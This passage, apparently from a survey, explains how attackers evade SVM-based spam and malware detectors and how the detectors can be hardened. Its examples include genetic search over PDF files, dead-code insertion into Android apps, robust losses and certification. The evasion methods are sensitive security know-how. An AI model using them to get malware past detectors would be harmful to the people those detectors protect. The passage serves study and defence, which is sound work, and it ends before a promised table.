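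The two services answered every query, and any grid of pixel values is a valid image. An attacker can't rely on either against a malware detector. The experiments also drew the surrogate's starting data from the same collection as the target's, as did those of Demontis and colleagues. These experiments show that an attack can work without the target's own training samples, but not how well it would work with data from a different source or period.

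### Wrong guesses about the features

In all these experiments, the attacker knew which features the target used. A spammer who guesses the vocabulary wrongly wastes some of his allowed changes on words that the filter ignores. If the target in the example with two linear models didn't use x₃ and x₄, the same step of length 1 would leave its score at 0.35 instead of 0.02.

Images are an easier case for the attacker, who can alter the pixels and let the target compute its own features from them. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used a deep neural network as the surrogate to compute attacks on the pixels. The targets, which included linear and RBF SVMs, used histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed description of edge directions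 in each part of an image. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels in most tests, and by at most 8 in the rest. They reduced the targets' accuracy by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value.

The result makes it hard to argue that hand-designed features protect a classifier, but the size of the drop is difficult to interpret. The classifiers were already weak, with cross-validation accuracies of only 41.3% for the linear SVM and 33.4% for the RBF SVM. Hsain and colleagues also made the test images by altering training images, and fitted the final classifiers to the full set of clean images. The classifiers had therefore probably seen the unaltered versions of the test images, and some of the drop may have occurred because they could no longer rely on memorisation, an effect that almost any change to the images would have had.

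They also found that the single-step fast gradient sign method did more damage to the SVMs, trees and nearest-neighbour models than a ten-step version of gradient descent, in every configuration. They attribute this to the longer search exploiting details of the surrogate that are lost in the conversion to edge features. If so, an attacker who is unsure of the target's features may do worse by minimising ĝ more thoroughly.

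## From feature vectors to working files

Minimising g produces a list of numbers, and the attacker still has to find a file that matches them. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, by Šrndić and Laskov, gives an example in which gradient descent produced values for a PDF file with a size of −426,760 bytes and an author name that contained eleven characters but had a length of zero. The closest file their software could build had a size of 26,782 bytes and an author name of length 11. The larger size also shifted the relative position of a form within the file, which was not meant to change.

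### The inverse feature-mapping problem

A detector's feature extractor is a function φ that turns an object z, such as an email or a program, into a vector x = φ(z). An attacker who has found a good change δ to x needs an object z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ. Such an object may not exist, or it may exist but no longer work. This is mostly not a problem for images, because the attacker can alter the pixels directly. For software, φ usually has neither an inverse nor a gradient.

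Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what an attack on real objects has to achieve. The attacker applies a sequence of changes T to the object z, subject to four constraints:

- Available transformations. He can use only changes that he is able to make automatically, which may mean additions but not removals.
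- Preserved semantics. The altered object must still do what the original did. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so in practice the object has to pass a set of tests.
- Plausibility. A person who inspects the object should find nothing odd about it.
- Robustness to preprocessing. The changes must survive any cleaning that happens before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

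Meeting these constraints usually forces the attacker to make further changes that he didn't want. Pierazzi's group call the results side-effect features, η, and the problem becomes

minimise g(φ(T(z))) = g(x + δ + η), subject to the four constraints

In the toy spam filter, misspelling "cheap" and adding "meeting" and "attached" lowered the score of the pills message from 4 to −1. But a stray "attached" looks odd, so suppose the spammer writes "see the attached invoice" and the filter gives "invoice" a weight of +1.5. The message now scores 0.5, and the filter blocks it. The side effects of adding words can also help the attacker, but he often can't calculate them in advance, which is another reason to aim for a score well below zero.

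Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on real objects exists only if an attack exists in feature space. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce every feature change that the feature-space constraints allow, which is nearly true for pixels. A thorough search in feature space that finds no evasion should therefore rule out a real one, but only if the simulated attacker can do everything that a real attacker can. In their 2013 simulation on PDF files, Biggio and colleagues assumed that removing content wasn't feasible, but later work on real files showed that it often is.

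### PDFrate, a detector in public use

PDFrate was an online service that gave any uploaded PDF a maliciousness score, which was the percentage of the 1,000 decision trees in its random forest that voted "malicious". Its designers had documented 135 of its 202 features, which included the file's size, the length of the author's name and the number of fonts. PDFrate searched a file's raw bytes for patterns instead of parsing it as a PDF reader would. Šrndić and Laskov could therefore insert content that PDFrate counted and PDF readers skipped. This let them set 35 features freely and increase another 33, together about a third of the total.

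They tested four attackers, all of whom knew these features. One knew nothing else, one also had PDFrate's training data, one also knew the type of classifier, and one had both the data and the classifier type. Attackers without the training data collected benign files through Google and malicious files from VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware.

In mimicry, the simpler attack, the attacker copies as many feature values as he can from a benign file. He tries this with 30 benign files and uploads only the version that does best against his own classifier. The other attack is gradient descent with the mimicry term that Biggio's group proposed earlier. A random forest has no useful gradient because its score changes in jumps, so the attacker trains an SVM with an RBF kernel as a surrogate and attacks that.

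The test used 100 malicious files, all from PDFrate's training data, which should have made them harder to disguise. Before the attack, 97 scored 100%. An attacker who knew only the features lowered the median score to about 42% with mimicry and 34% with the SVM surrogate. When the attacker also knew the training data, the surrogate attack lowered the median to 29%. The lowest median, 28%, came from mimicry by an attacker who knew the classifier as well. PDFrate had no official threshold, but with a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the files would have evaded detection in every test except mimicry by the attacker who knew only the features.

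The surrogate worked surprisingly well without the training data. It was 99.5% accurate on the attacker's own files but only 61% accurate on PDFrate's training files, and it classified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as benign before any change. The mimicry term probably helped, since it can work even when the surrogate's boundary is in the wrong place. However, the attacker misjudged the attack's success. A random forest trained on the collected files gave one set of altered files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave the same files 37%. When the attacker trained the forest on PDFrate's own data, the forest's median was 29% and PDFrate's was 28%.

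Šrndić and Laskov checked with a separate malware analysis service that all the altered files were still malicious. But their attack is not very robust to preprocessing. They admit that the inserted content is trivial to detect for anyone who knows what to look for, and a detector that parsed files properly would ignore it. They believe an attacker could hide the changes better, at the risk of breaking some files.

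They also tested a defence that PDFrate's designers had proposed, in which the defender alters some of the malicious training files the way an attacker is expected to. The designers assumed an attacker would give the most important features random values typical of benign files. Training on such samples stopped that attack, but accuracy against the mimicry attack remained below 10%. Training on mimicry samples restored accuracy against the mimicry attack, so the defender has to guess the attack correctly.

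The attack that the designers had feared severely reduced the detector's accuracy when applied to feature vectors. But when Šrndić and Laskov built real files, it had some effect with one or two altered features and almost none with more. They could change only five of the ten most important features, and each change caused other, unintended changes.

### A search that keeps only working files

An attacker can also skip feature vectors, alter real files at random and keep the changes that work. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) did this with genetic programming, a search method modelled on mutation and selection. Their attacker doesn't know the model or its exact features, but can submit unlimited files and see each one's score.

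The search makes 48 altered copies of a malicious PDF by deleting parts of it, or by inserting or substituting material from three benign files. It opens each copy in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, and checks whether it contacts the same internet addresses as the original. Among the copies that still work, it favours those with the lowest scores and alters them again, for up to 20 generations. It also reuses sequences of changes that succeeded on earlier files.

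One target was a local copy of PDFrate that Šrndić and Laskov had built from the 135 documented features. The other was Hidost, the RBF SVM for which they had reported an evasion rate of 0.025% in 2013. Hidost treats a PDF as a tree of objects and uses 6,087 features, each recording whether a path exists in the tree. Xu and colleagues ran the search on 500 malicious files, using one desktop computer.

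| | PDFrate | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Files for which the search found an evasion | 500 | 500 |
| Evasive variants found | 16,985 | 2,859 |
| Average time per file | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |

Running files in the sandbox took most of the time. Some of the evasions were very simple. Inserting a single page from a benign document got 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate. In a similar case, adding several pages lowered a file's score from 99.8% to 43%, mainly because the pages contained fonts. Most malicious PDFs in the training data had no text and therefore no fonts, and PDFrate had learned to associate missing fonts with malicious files.

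Of the variants that evaded Hidost, 73% both added and removed content, and another 1% only removed it. A simulation that allows only additions would miss all of these. The remaining 27% only added content, so Hidost was also vulnerable to the kind of attack its designers had considered.

Variants made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 files, but variants made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two. Changing the tree of objects also changes the counts and positions that PDFrate measures, whereas many changes to those counts don't affect the paths that Hidost uses.

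The perfect score against Hidost needs a correction. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) reported a bug in the attack software that made it evaluate Hidost on the wrong feature vectors. After they fixed it, the attack failed on 16% of their test files. The bug may also explain why Hidost missed 882 of 1,384 malicious files before the search began, when Xu's group was choosing its 500 files. Hidost had originally missed 28 of 5,000. The corrected evasion rate of 84% is still far above the original 0.025%.

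The 500 files were not a random sample of PDF malware either. Xu's group started with 10,980 files and dropped most of them because the sandbox recorded no network activity. The rest all exploited one of two old flaws in Adobe's PDF reader. An attacker who wrote his own malware could more easily check that it still worked, so the selection probably doesn't overstate the danger by much. Access to the detector's exact scores matters more. Xu and colleagues concede that hiding the scores or adding noise might make their search infeasible, though an attacker could still try variants that had evaded a similar detector.

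### Android apps and the cost of a feature

Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on Drebin is the most direct test of a linear SVM on working software. Drebin describes an Android app by yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains. An attacker who knows the weights exactly can tell which features count most towards a benign verdict. But he can't add a feature by itself, because a reference to a component makes sense only with the code that supports it, and that code has features of its own.

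Their attack takes whole pieces of working code from benign apps and adds them to the malicious app as code that never runs. To estimate each piece's side effects, it first adds the piece to an almost empty app and records which features appear. It discards any piece that would raise the score overall, then adds the most useful of the rest until the malicious app's score is low enough. To keep the result plausible, it lets each piece add at most one new permission, which can't be one that Android lists as dangerous.

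The dataset contained 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018, about a third of which served as the test set. The second target was Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin that spreads the weight more evenly over the features, so evasion requires more changes. The milder version of the attack only had to bring the score below zero, while the stronger version had to make it about as low as that of a typical benign app.

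| Detector and target score | Malicious apps detected before the attack | Apps built without software errors | Evasion rate of the apps built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, below zero | 5,330 of 5,952 | 89.5% | 100% |
| Drebin, typical benign score | 5,330 of 5,952 | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, below zero | 4,108 of 5,952 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, typical benign score | 4,108 of 5,952 | 73.3% | 100% |

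The paper's headline figure, the 100% in the last column, excludes apps that the software failed to build. If those count as failed attacks, the success rate is between 73.3% and 89.5%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research tool, not to a theoretical obstacle. That is plausible, but failures were more common when the attack had to add more code, so hardening did make the attack less reliable with the tools available. Sec-SVM also missed 31% of unaltered malicious apps, compared with 10% for Drebin, partly because of how the researchers trained it.

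The check on behaviour was weaker than the one in the PDF experiment. Pierazzi's group installed and started the altered apps on an emulator but didn't confirm that the malicious part still ran. For that they relied on the attack's design, which leaves the original code in place and never executes the added code.

Adding the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes. Evading Sec-SVM required more new features, but the resulting apps differed little from those that evaded Drebin in the general statistics that might look suspicious, and most stayed within the normal range for benign apps. One piece of code can add many features at once, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. The transfer experiments on Drebin allowed up to 30 added features, but nothing in this attack suggests that a real attacker would have to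 stop there. A defence that forces attackers to change more features may therefore look much stronger in feature space than it is in practice.

### Defences built in feature space

Most methods for making a classifier robust nevertheless rely on simulated attacks in feature space, because real attacks are slow to run. Tong and colleagues tested whether the resulting detectors withstand attacks with real files. Their simulated attacker changes the features directly to lower the detector's score, with a penalty for the squared distance from the original sample. They added the evasive vectors to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process. For comparison, they did the same with real files from the genetic search. They then ran the genetic search against every detector, starting from 100 malicious files kept out of training.

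All the detectors were SVMs with an RBF kernel. The detector that Xu's group had called Hidost was called SL2013 by Tong's group. Tong's group used "Hidost" only for a later version with 961 features. They also trained SVMs on PDFrate's 135 documented features, once with the original numbers and once with each feature recording only whether its value was zero. The table shows the share of the 100 files for which the search found no evasion.

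| Detector | Original | Retrained on simulated attacks | Retrained on real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost, later version | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFrate features, numbers | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFrate features, yes or no | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

For the two detectors that use the file's structure, retraining on simulated attacks helped a lot, but about a third of the files could still evade detection. For the PDFrate features, it worked at least as well as retraining on real attacks. So how well a feature-space defence works depends on the features and is hard to predict.

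Retraining on simulated attacks also generally made the detectors worse on unaltered files at very low false positive rates, where a malware detector has to operate. Retraining on real attacks had much less effect, and the later version of Hidost even improved at the lowest false positive rates. One likely reason is that simulated attacks include changes that no working file could have, and retraining the detector to resist them makes it ignore useful evidence.

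The yes-or-no version of the PDFrate features withstood the genetic search without any retraining, which surprised Tong and colleagues. This may be partly because adding seventy fonts to a file has the same effect as adding one when features are yes-or-no, but can have a much larger effect when they are numeric. Switching to yes-or-no features is easy, though a failed search doesn't prove that no evasion exists.

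To improve the simulation, Tong's group looked for what they call conserved features, which can't be changed individually without breaking the malware. A malicious PDF that relies on a script needs the objects that hold and start the script, but not an author's name. Many harmless documents also have these features, so they aren't necessarily the best ones for separating malicious from benign files, and standard feature-selection methods don't find them. When the simulated attacker had to leave the conserved features unchanged, retraining became effective for the structure-based detectors as well.

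The high figures for retraining on real attacks come from a test against the same attack used in the retraining. When Tong and colleagues tried several other attacks, the detectors retrained on attacks from the genetic search proved fragile, much as PDFrate's defence had failed against an attack its designers hadn't expected. Detectors retrained on simulated attacks with conserved features held up well against all of them, even an attack that could alter the conserved features. A simulation that covers many possible changes, including some unrealistic ones, may therefore prepare a detector better than a single realistic attack.

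### How realistic are these attacks?

In all of these experiments, the attackers were researchers working on targets that suited them. Šrndić and Laskov chose PDFrate because its features were documented, its training data was available, and nobody was regularly retraining it. They note that more prominent malware detectors use features that are either unknown or much harder to control. They didn't attempt an attack without knowledge of the features because they knew of no method for one. The genetic search came closer to such an attack two years later, but it required both the detector's scores and a rough idea of what the detector measured.

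The malware contains some evidence of what real attackers do. Xu and colleagues found that some malicious PDFs were deliberately malformed, so that a detector would have trouble parsing them while the victim's PDF reader still opened them. When they rewrote the files in a standard form, some that had looked different turned out to be identical. These attackers were evading detection by disguising the file format, which requires no knowledge of a classifier's weights or gradient. The missing fonts and metadata suggest many of them made little effort to resemble ordinary documents. The detectors' accuracy of over 99% on such files depended partly on that lack of effort.

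Malware writers can also use an older method, compressing or scrambling the code so that a detector can't read it. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that their attack is still useful because antivirus companies often flag a program merely for hiding its code, so an attacker who wants to disguise many apps may prefer to add ordinary-looking code. They conclude that someone could sell such disguises as a service. Their running times support this, but they report no case of anyone doing it.

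## Making SVMs harder to evade

Retraining on altered files prepares a detector for attacks that its designer knows how to generate. The designer of a linear SVM doesn't need to generate attacks, because a formula gives the damage from the most harmful change within a set limit. The designer can include this formula directly in the training objective. Most methods of hardening SVMs build on this idea but make different assumptions about what the attacker can do.

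### The robust hinge loss

Soft-margin training penalises each sample by its shortfall ξ, which equals the hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − y·g(x))

The loss is zero for a sample that lies on the correct side of the boundary and clear of the margin, and it grows in proportion to the shortfall otherwise. Suppose an attacker adds a change δ of size at most d_max. The loss becomes

max(0, 1 − y·g(x) − y·w·δ)

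The attacker wants −y·w·δ to be as large as possible. By the same argument that gave the distance to a linear boundary, its largest value is d_max‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + d_max‖w‖\*)

Training on the sum of these losses is still a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Since only malicious senders disguise their samples, the designer can add the extra term for malicious samples alone.

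Suppose two filters each have four features and b = −2. The first has weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and the second has (1, 1, 1, 1). Both give the sample (1, 1, 1, 1) a score of 2, so its ordinary hinge loss is zero under either filter. If the features are words, removing the first word lowers the first filter's score to −2, and the message gets through. Each word removed lowers the second filter's score by only 1, and a score of 0 still counts as malicious, so the spammer has to remove three words.

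The table shows each filter's dual norm, the distance from the sample to the boundary, and the robust hinge loss for a budget of 1.

| Attacker's distance | (4, 0, 0, 0): norm, distance, loss | (1, 1, 1, 1): norm, distance, loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 4, 0.5, 3 | 1, 2, 0 |
| ℓ₂ | 4, 0.5, 3 | 2, 1, 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 4, 0.5, 3 | 4, 0.5, 3 |

Spreading the weights evenly across features helps a lot against an attacker who makes a few large changes, but not at all against one who makes small changes to every feature. Defending against one of these attackers can even weaken the defence against the other. Protection against small changes to every feature (ℓ∞ changes) means penalising the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero and leave a few large ones. This makes a spam filter easier to evade for a spammer who can remove only one or two words.

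Limits on the attacker change the extra term. If he can only add words, only the negative weights help him, so he can't evade a filter that has none. But such a filter ignores all the words that suggest a message is legitimate.

### Regularisation as protection

The standard SVM objective already penalises large weights through the term ½‖w‖². Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that this amounts to training against an adversary of a particular kind. Their adversary moves the training samples to increase the total hinge loss, and the sizes of all the movements together can't exceed c. If no hyperplane separates the training data, the worst total he can cause is exactly

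Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢg(xᵢ)) + c‖w‖\*

Minimising this expression is the same as training an SVM with a penalty on the norm of w. The usual SVM penalises the squared norm, but the two versions give the same classifiers if one adjusts the constant that balances the two terms.

Moving a sample by one unit raises its loss by at most ‖w‖\*, so an adversary with budget c can add at most c‖w‖\*. Because the data aren't separable, any boundary misclassifies at least one sample, which already has a positive loss. The adversary can add the full c‖w‖\* by using the whole budget on that sample. With separable data, he might have to use part of the budget to move a sample to the margin, where its loss begins, so c‖w‖\* is then only an upper bound.

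The theorem assumes that all the samples share one budget, c, whereas in an evasion attack each spammer has a separate budget. To cover 1,000 samples that can each move by d_max, c would have to be 1,000 times d_max. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor consider it too conservative to assume the worst change to every sample at once. That is reasonable for noise, which rarely pushes all the samples in the most harmful direction, but spammers do push them that way. The theorem is therefore a better explanation of why regularised classifiers tolerate noise than of how they would perform against evasion. Still, it agrees qualitatively with the transfer experiments on digits, in which strongly regularised SVMs were harder to evade.

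The theorem also suggests that the designer should choose the norm to suit the expected changes to the samples. The usual penalty suits samples that can move equally far in all directions. For natural variation, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor propose splitting the training data in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, to see the directions in which samples differ. That wouldn't show which changes are easy for an attacker to make, so a spam filter's designer would have to work that out separately.

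For kernel SVMs, the same result holds in the kernel's feature space, with two complications. Training data are always separable there under a Gaussian kernel, so the expression is only an upper bound. The attacker also changes the real input x, not its image Φ(x) in that space. For the Gaussian kernel, the two movements are related by

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ = √(2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖²))

Multiplying this by ‖w‖ gives a limit on how far a change δ can move the score. In the earlier one-feature detector, with a malicious support vector at 0, a legitimate one at 2, γ = 1 and b = 0, ‖w‖ is 1.40 and a sample at 0.5 scores 0.67. The limit guarantees that no change smaller than 0.35 evades the detector, while the boundary is actually 0.5 away. The guaranteed distance is too small because the limit also covers directions in the kernel's feature space that no change to a real input can produce.

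Yadav and colleagues avoid this problem by working with the input directly. A kernel machine has no single weight vector for its input features, but near any one sample its score is roughly linear, and the gradient plays the part of w. They train on

Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ)) + L·d_max Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖\* + (λ/2)‖f‖²

where f is the score, ℓ is the loss and L is the steepest slope the loss can have. For a linear classifier, the gradient is w everywhere, and the middle term becomes the number of samples times L·d_max‖w‖\*. For a curved one, the formula is an approximation that gets worse as the budget grows. It is also expensive. Training a ten-class model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, took about 24 hours, compared with about 30 seconds for the same kind of model without the middle term.

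### Deleted features and capped weights

In 2006 Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis proposed an SVM for a more specific attacker, who can delete up to K features from each sample. Deleting feature i from a malicious sample lowers its score by wᵢxᵢ, so the attacker deletes the K features with the largest positive contributions. The worst-case loss is

max(0, 1 − g(x) + the sum of the K largest positive values of wᵢxᵢ)

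For legitimate samples, the signs are reversed. In the example with four words, deleting one word gives the filter with weights (4, 0, 0, 0) a loss of 3 and the filter with even weights a loss of 0. With two deletions, the losses are 3 and 1. Globerson and Roweis showed how to turn the training problem into a quadratic program, the same type of problem as ordinary SVM training.

This loss depends on the samples, unlike a general penalty on large weights. A feature with a large weight does no harm if it always occurs with plenty of other evidence, because deleting it still leaves a high score. But the method doesn't protect against good word attacks, which add words instead of deleting them.

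Demontis and colleagues introduced Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin that limits the weights directly, in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017). If no weight exceeds k in absolute value, adding or removing one yes-or-no feature lowers the score by at most k. An app that scores 2 then needs at least two changes to bring its score down to 0 if k = 1, and at least eight if k = 0.25.

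*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* compared Sec-SVM with the ordinary SVM and with an older method of evening out weights. The older method trained 50 linear SVMs, each on a random 80% of the samples and 50% of the features, and combined them into one linear classifier. Each SVM lacks half of the features, so it has to rely on weaker ones when the strongest are missing, which makes the combined weights more even. Drebin extracts more than a million features from the apps, but Demontis and colleagues found that its accuracy stayed about the same with 10,000.

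They also tried using only features from an app's manifest, the file in which it declares its components and permissions. An attacker can't remove these features, which limits how closely he can imitate a benign app. But the detector then can't use any information from the app's code.

Capping the weights reduces accuracy somewhat because the detector can no longer rely heavily on its best evidence. In the earlier tests on working apps, Sec-SVM missed more unaltered malware than the ordinary SVM, but the cap probably caused only part of that gap. Pierazzi and colleagues trained Sec-SVM as a single-layer neural network, clipping the weights at each step. They attribute part of the gap to this training method, which converged less well than the standard SVM software, and the rest to the defence itself.

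The cap also limits the effect of each changed feature but not of each inserted piece of code, so it didn't stop their attack.

### Modelling the attacker's choices

Yan Zhou and colleagues (2012) developed SVMs for two kinds of attacker, both of whom move only malicious samples. The free-range attacker can shift every feature a fixed fraction of the way towards its highest or lowest possible value. If features range from 0 to 1 and the fraction is one half, this attacker can lower all four features of the sample (1, 1, 1, 1) to 0.5, and both example filters then give it a score of 0. Spreading the weights evenly doesn't help against this attacker, much as it doesn't help against one with an ℓ∞ budget.

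The restrained attacker can move a sample only part of the way towards a legitimate one, and the farther apart the two are, the smaller the fraction of that distance he can cover. The reason for this limit is that a spam message that looks exactly like a work email no longer advertises anything. Zhou's group found that training against the free-range attacker could be much too pessimistic when the real attacks were weaker than expected. The SVM trained against the restrained attacker did better over a wide range of attack strengths.

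Both models assume that the attacker gains whenever the filter does worse. Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer dropped this assumption in a series of studies of "prediction games". The learner chooses the classifier's parameters, the attacker chooses how to transform the data, and each has its own loss function. A spammer may gain a lot from a message that gets through, lose something with every change to it, and not care whether the filter blocks legitimate mail.

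In Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 version, the learner and the attacker choose at the same time. The learner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own. If there are several equilibria, the learner might prepare for one while the attacker plays another, so Brückner and Scheffer worked out conditions under which only one exists. In their 2011 version, the learner moves first and the attacker responds after seeing the classifier, which economists call a Stackelberg game. This fits evasion with perfect knowledge better, but it is harder to solve because the learner has to predict the attacker's best response to every classifier it might choose.

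Dalvi and colleagues had already treated spam filtering as a game, but in their model the spammer assumes the filter hasn't been adjusted. An equilibrium doesn't require either side to be naive, but the learner must know the attacker's objective. An attacker who has a different objective, or who makes a mistake, may send something the classifier wasn't trained for. The robust hinge loss requires only a distance measure and a budget, though these are also guesses about what changes the attacker can make.

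### Kernels, error costs and features

Paolo Russu and colleagues (2016) wanted to make kernel machines harder to evade without increasing training time. They kept the standard training method but changed the regulariser, the kernel and its parameters, and the penalties for the two kinds of error. A higher penalty for missed malicious samples makes the boundary enclose the legitimate data more tightly.

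The one-feature detector shows why this helps. With b = −0.1, it accepts every sample to the left of −1.52, where there are no training data. With b = 0.1, it accepts only samples between about 1.07 and 3.52, around the legitimate support vector at 2. An attacker then has to mimic legitimate samples. But legitimate samples of an unfamiliar kind will also fall outside the enclosed region, so the detector will raise more false alarms.

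The choice of features also affects how easily an SVM can be evaded. Standard feature selection keeps the smallest set that gives good accuracy, and a small set gives the attacker fewer features to change. Fei Zhang and colleagues therefore selected features by accuracy plus a weighted estimate of how many changes an attacker would need on average, so a slightly less accurate set can be chosen if evading it takes more work. Han and Rubinstein note that other researchers disagree and recommend using more features against evasion, not fewer. The two positions may be compatible. An extra feature helps if it adds evidence that the attacker can't easily fake, but an easily changed feature with a large weight gives the attacker another way to evade the classifier.

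### Proving that no evasion exists

Verification tries to prove that no evasion exists, which a failed attack can't do. For a linear SVM with an ordinary distance budget, the formula for an input's distance to the decision boundary is enough. For kernel SVMs, Francesco Ranzato and Marco Zanella (2019) used abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that computes with sets of inputs instead of single ones.

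The simplest version uses intervals. Take the one-feature detector with b = 0 and a sample at −0.5, where gradient descent failed to find an evasion at any budget. Its score is

g(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 2)²)

With a budget of 0.8, the altered sample lies between −1.3 and 0.3. In that interval, the first term is at least 0.18 and the second is at most 0.06, so the score is at least 0.13 and no evasion exists.

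With a budget of 1.2, the interval runs from −1.7 to 0.7. The first term is now at least 0.06 and the second at most 0.18, which gives a lower limit of −0.13, so the method can't tell whether evasion is possible. Evasion is still impossible, because the boundary is 1.5 away. The limit is too low because the calculation takes the first term at the left end of the interval and the second at the right end, and no single sample can be at both ends. Ranzato and Zanella reduced this kind of error by also tracking how intermediate results depend on the same input features.

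The certification method is sound but incomplete. If it certifies a sample as robust, no attack within the budget can succeed, but a sample it fails to certify may or may not be vulnerable. Each proof covers only one sample, one budget and one set of allowed changes, so it doesn't guarantee how the detector will behave on unseen malware.

### Are kernel machines naturally robust?

Yadav and colleagues claim that kernel machines are more robust than neural networks even without special training, and that their accuracy falls more gradually as the attack budget grows. They tested kernel machines trained with three losses: hinge (SVMs), squared (kernel ridge regression) and logistic (kernel logistic regression). Each used either the Gaussian kernel or the Laplacian kernel, which uses distance where the Gaussian uses squared distance. The neural networks included LeNet, a small network for image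 recognition, and some networks with adversarial training, which uses images altered by attacks.

Most of the tests used three sets of small greyscale images: Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and QMNIST (handwritten digits). Each type of model used the settings that gave the best accuracy on unaltered validation images, so the settings weren't chosen for robustness. The main attacker had perfect knowledge and could change every pixel by up to a fixed number of brightness levels out of 255. The attack used projected gradient descent with 100 steps, or a version that adapts its step size.

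The table gives the percentage of images that models without adversarial training classified correctly under the 100-step attack.

| Model | Fashion-MNIST: budget 0 | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST: budget 0 | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
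| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the kernel machines did far better than LeNet. On KMNIST, the Laplacian models overtook LeNet only at larger budgets, and the Gaussian SVM did worse than LeNet at every budget up to 40/255. A much larger network, WideResNet, was more accurate than LeNet on unaltered images but lost accuracy faster as the budget grew, so LeNet's small size doesn't explain its vulnerability.

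The most striking result was on KMNIST, where Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept an accuracy of 73.4% at a budget of 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet and 20.1% for an adversarially trained network without LeNet's image-specific layers. The Gaussian SVM kept 16.2% and Gaussian ridge regression 12.5%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. In an appendix, the Gaussian SVM's accuracy at the same budget is lower, at 3.9%, about the same as the 4.1% for LeNet without adversarial training.

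The Gaussian kernel alone can't explain the 73.4%, since two other models with that kernel did badly. The adversarially trained networks were at a disadvantage, because they had trained against changes of up to 16/255 and the test allowed changes two and a half times as large. Logistic regression also lost some accuracy on unaltered images. On Fashion-MNIST, the Gaussian version classified 87.0% correctly, against 90.5% for LeNet. That loss might be too large for a security system with a strict limit on false alarms.

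A larger doubt is whether the attack was strong enough. Gradient attacks can fail because the gradient is uninformative, so Yadav and colleagues also ran an attack that uses only the model's outputs. It estimates the gradient from differences in loss between pairs of nearby points in random directions. If this attack had done more damage than gradient descent, the gradients would have been misleading.

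Gradients were misleading for classifiers that approximate the Laplacian kernel with random features. On KMNIST at 40/255, one such classifier kept 71.2% accuracy under gradient descent but only 8.1% under the attack without gradients. For the other models, including Gaussian logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST, gradient descent did more damage than the attack without gradients, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models' gradients weren't misleading. But they don't report this check for Gaussian logistic regression on KMNIST, the dataset with the 73.4% figure.

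The check is weak. It estimated each gradient from 16 random directions, or 32 for logistic regression, in images with 784 pixels. Against the Gaussian SVM on KMNIST at 32/255, it reduced accuracy only to 71.1%, while gradient descent reduced it to 13.7%. The check can still expose badly misleading gradients, but a model that withstands it may be vulnerable to a better search.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they used attacks developed for neural networks, which may make kernel machines look more robust than they are. They think this is unlikely, because a kernel machine should have a smooth loss that gradient attacks can follow. But the Gaussian kernel is nearly flat far from the support vectors, even though it is smooth. They also found that Laplacian models with a narrower kernel were generally more robust to strong gradient attacks, but in Han and Rubinstein's tests, narrowing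 the Gaussian kernel made gradient descent fail.

Yadav and colleagues report that Gaussian models are robust with proper tuning, but an earlier thesis by T. T. Wang (2021) found that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. Yadav and colleagues give no theoretical guarantee, and their Gaussian SVM results differ a great deal between Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST.

The advantage is also less clear on other data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the tests covered only five pairs of classes, and LeNet withstood the per-pixel attack better than the kernel machines. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, one Gaussian model classified only 62.6% of the unaltered images correctly.

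Three tests on tabular data are more relevant to spam and malware detection, where features have different ranges and meanings. The attack had to follow rules inferred from the data, such as avoiding combinations of values that never occur. The tests compared a neural network with kernel ridge regression and with a recursive feature machine, a kernel machine that learns how much each feature should count. They didn't include SVMs. The table shows the accuracy at the middle of three budgets, after the attack adjusted the altered samples to satisfy the rules.

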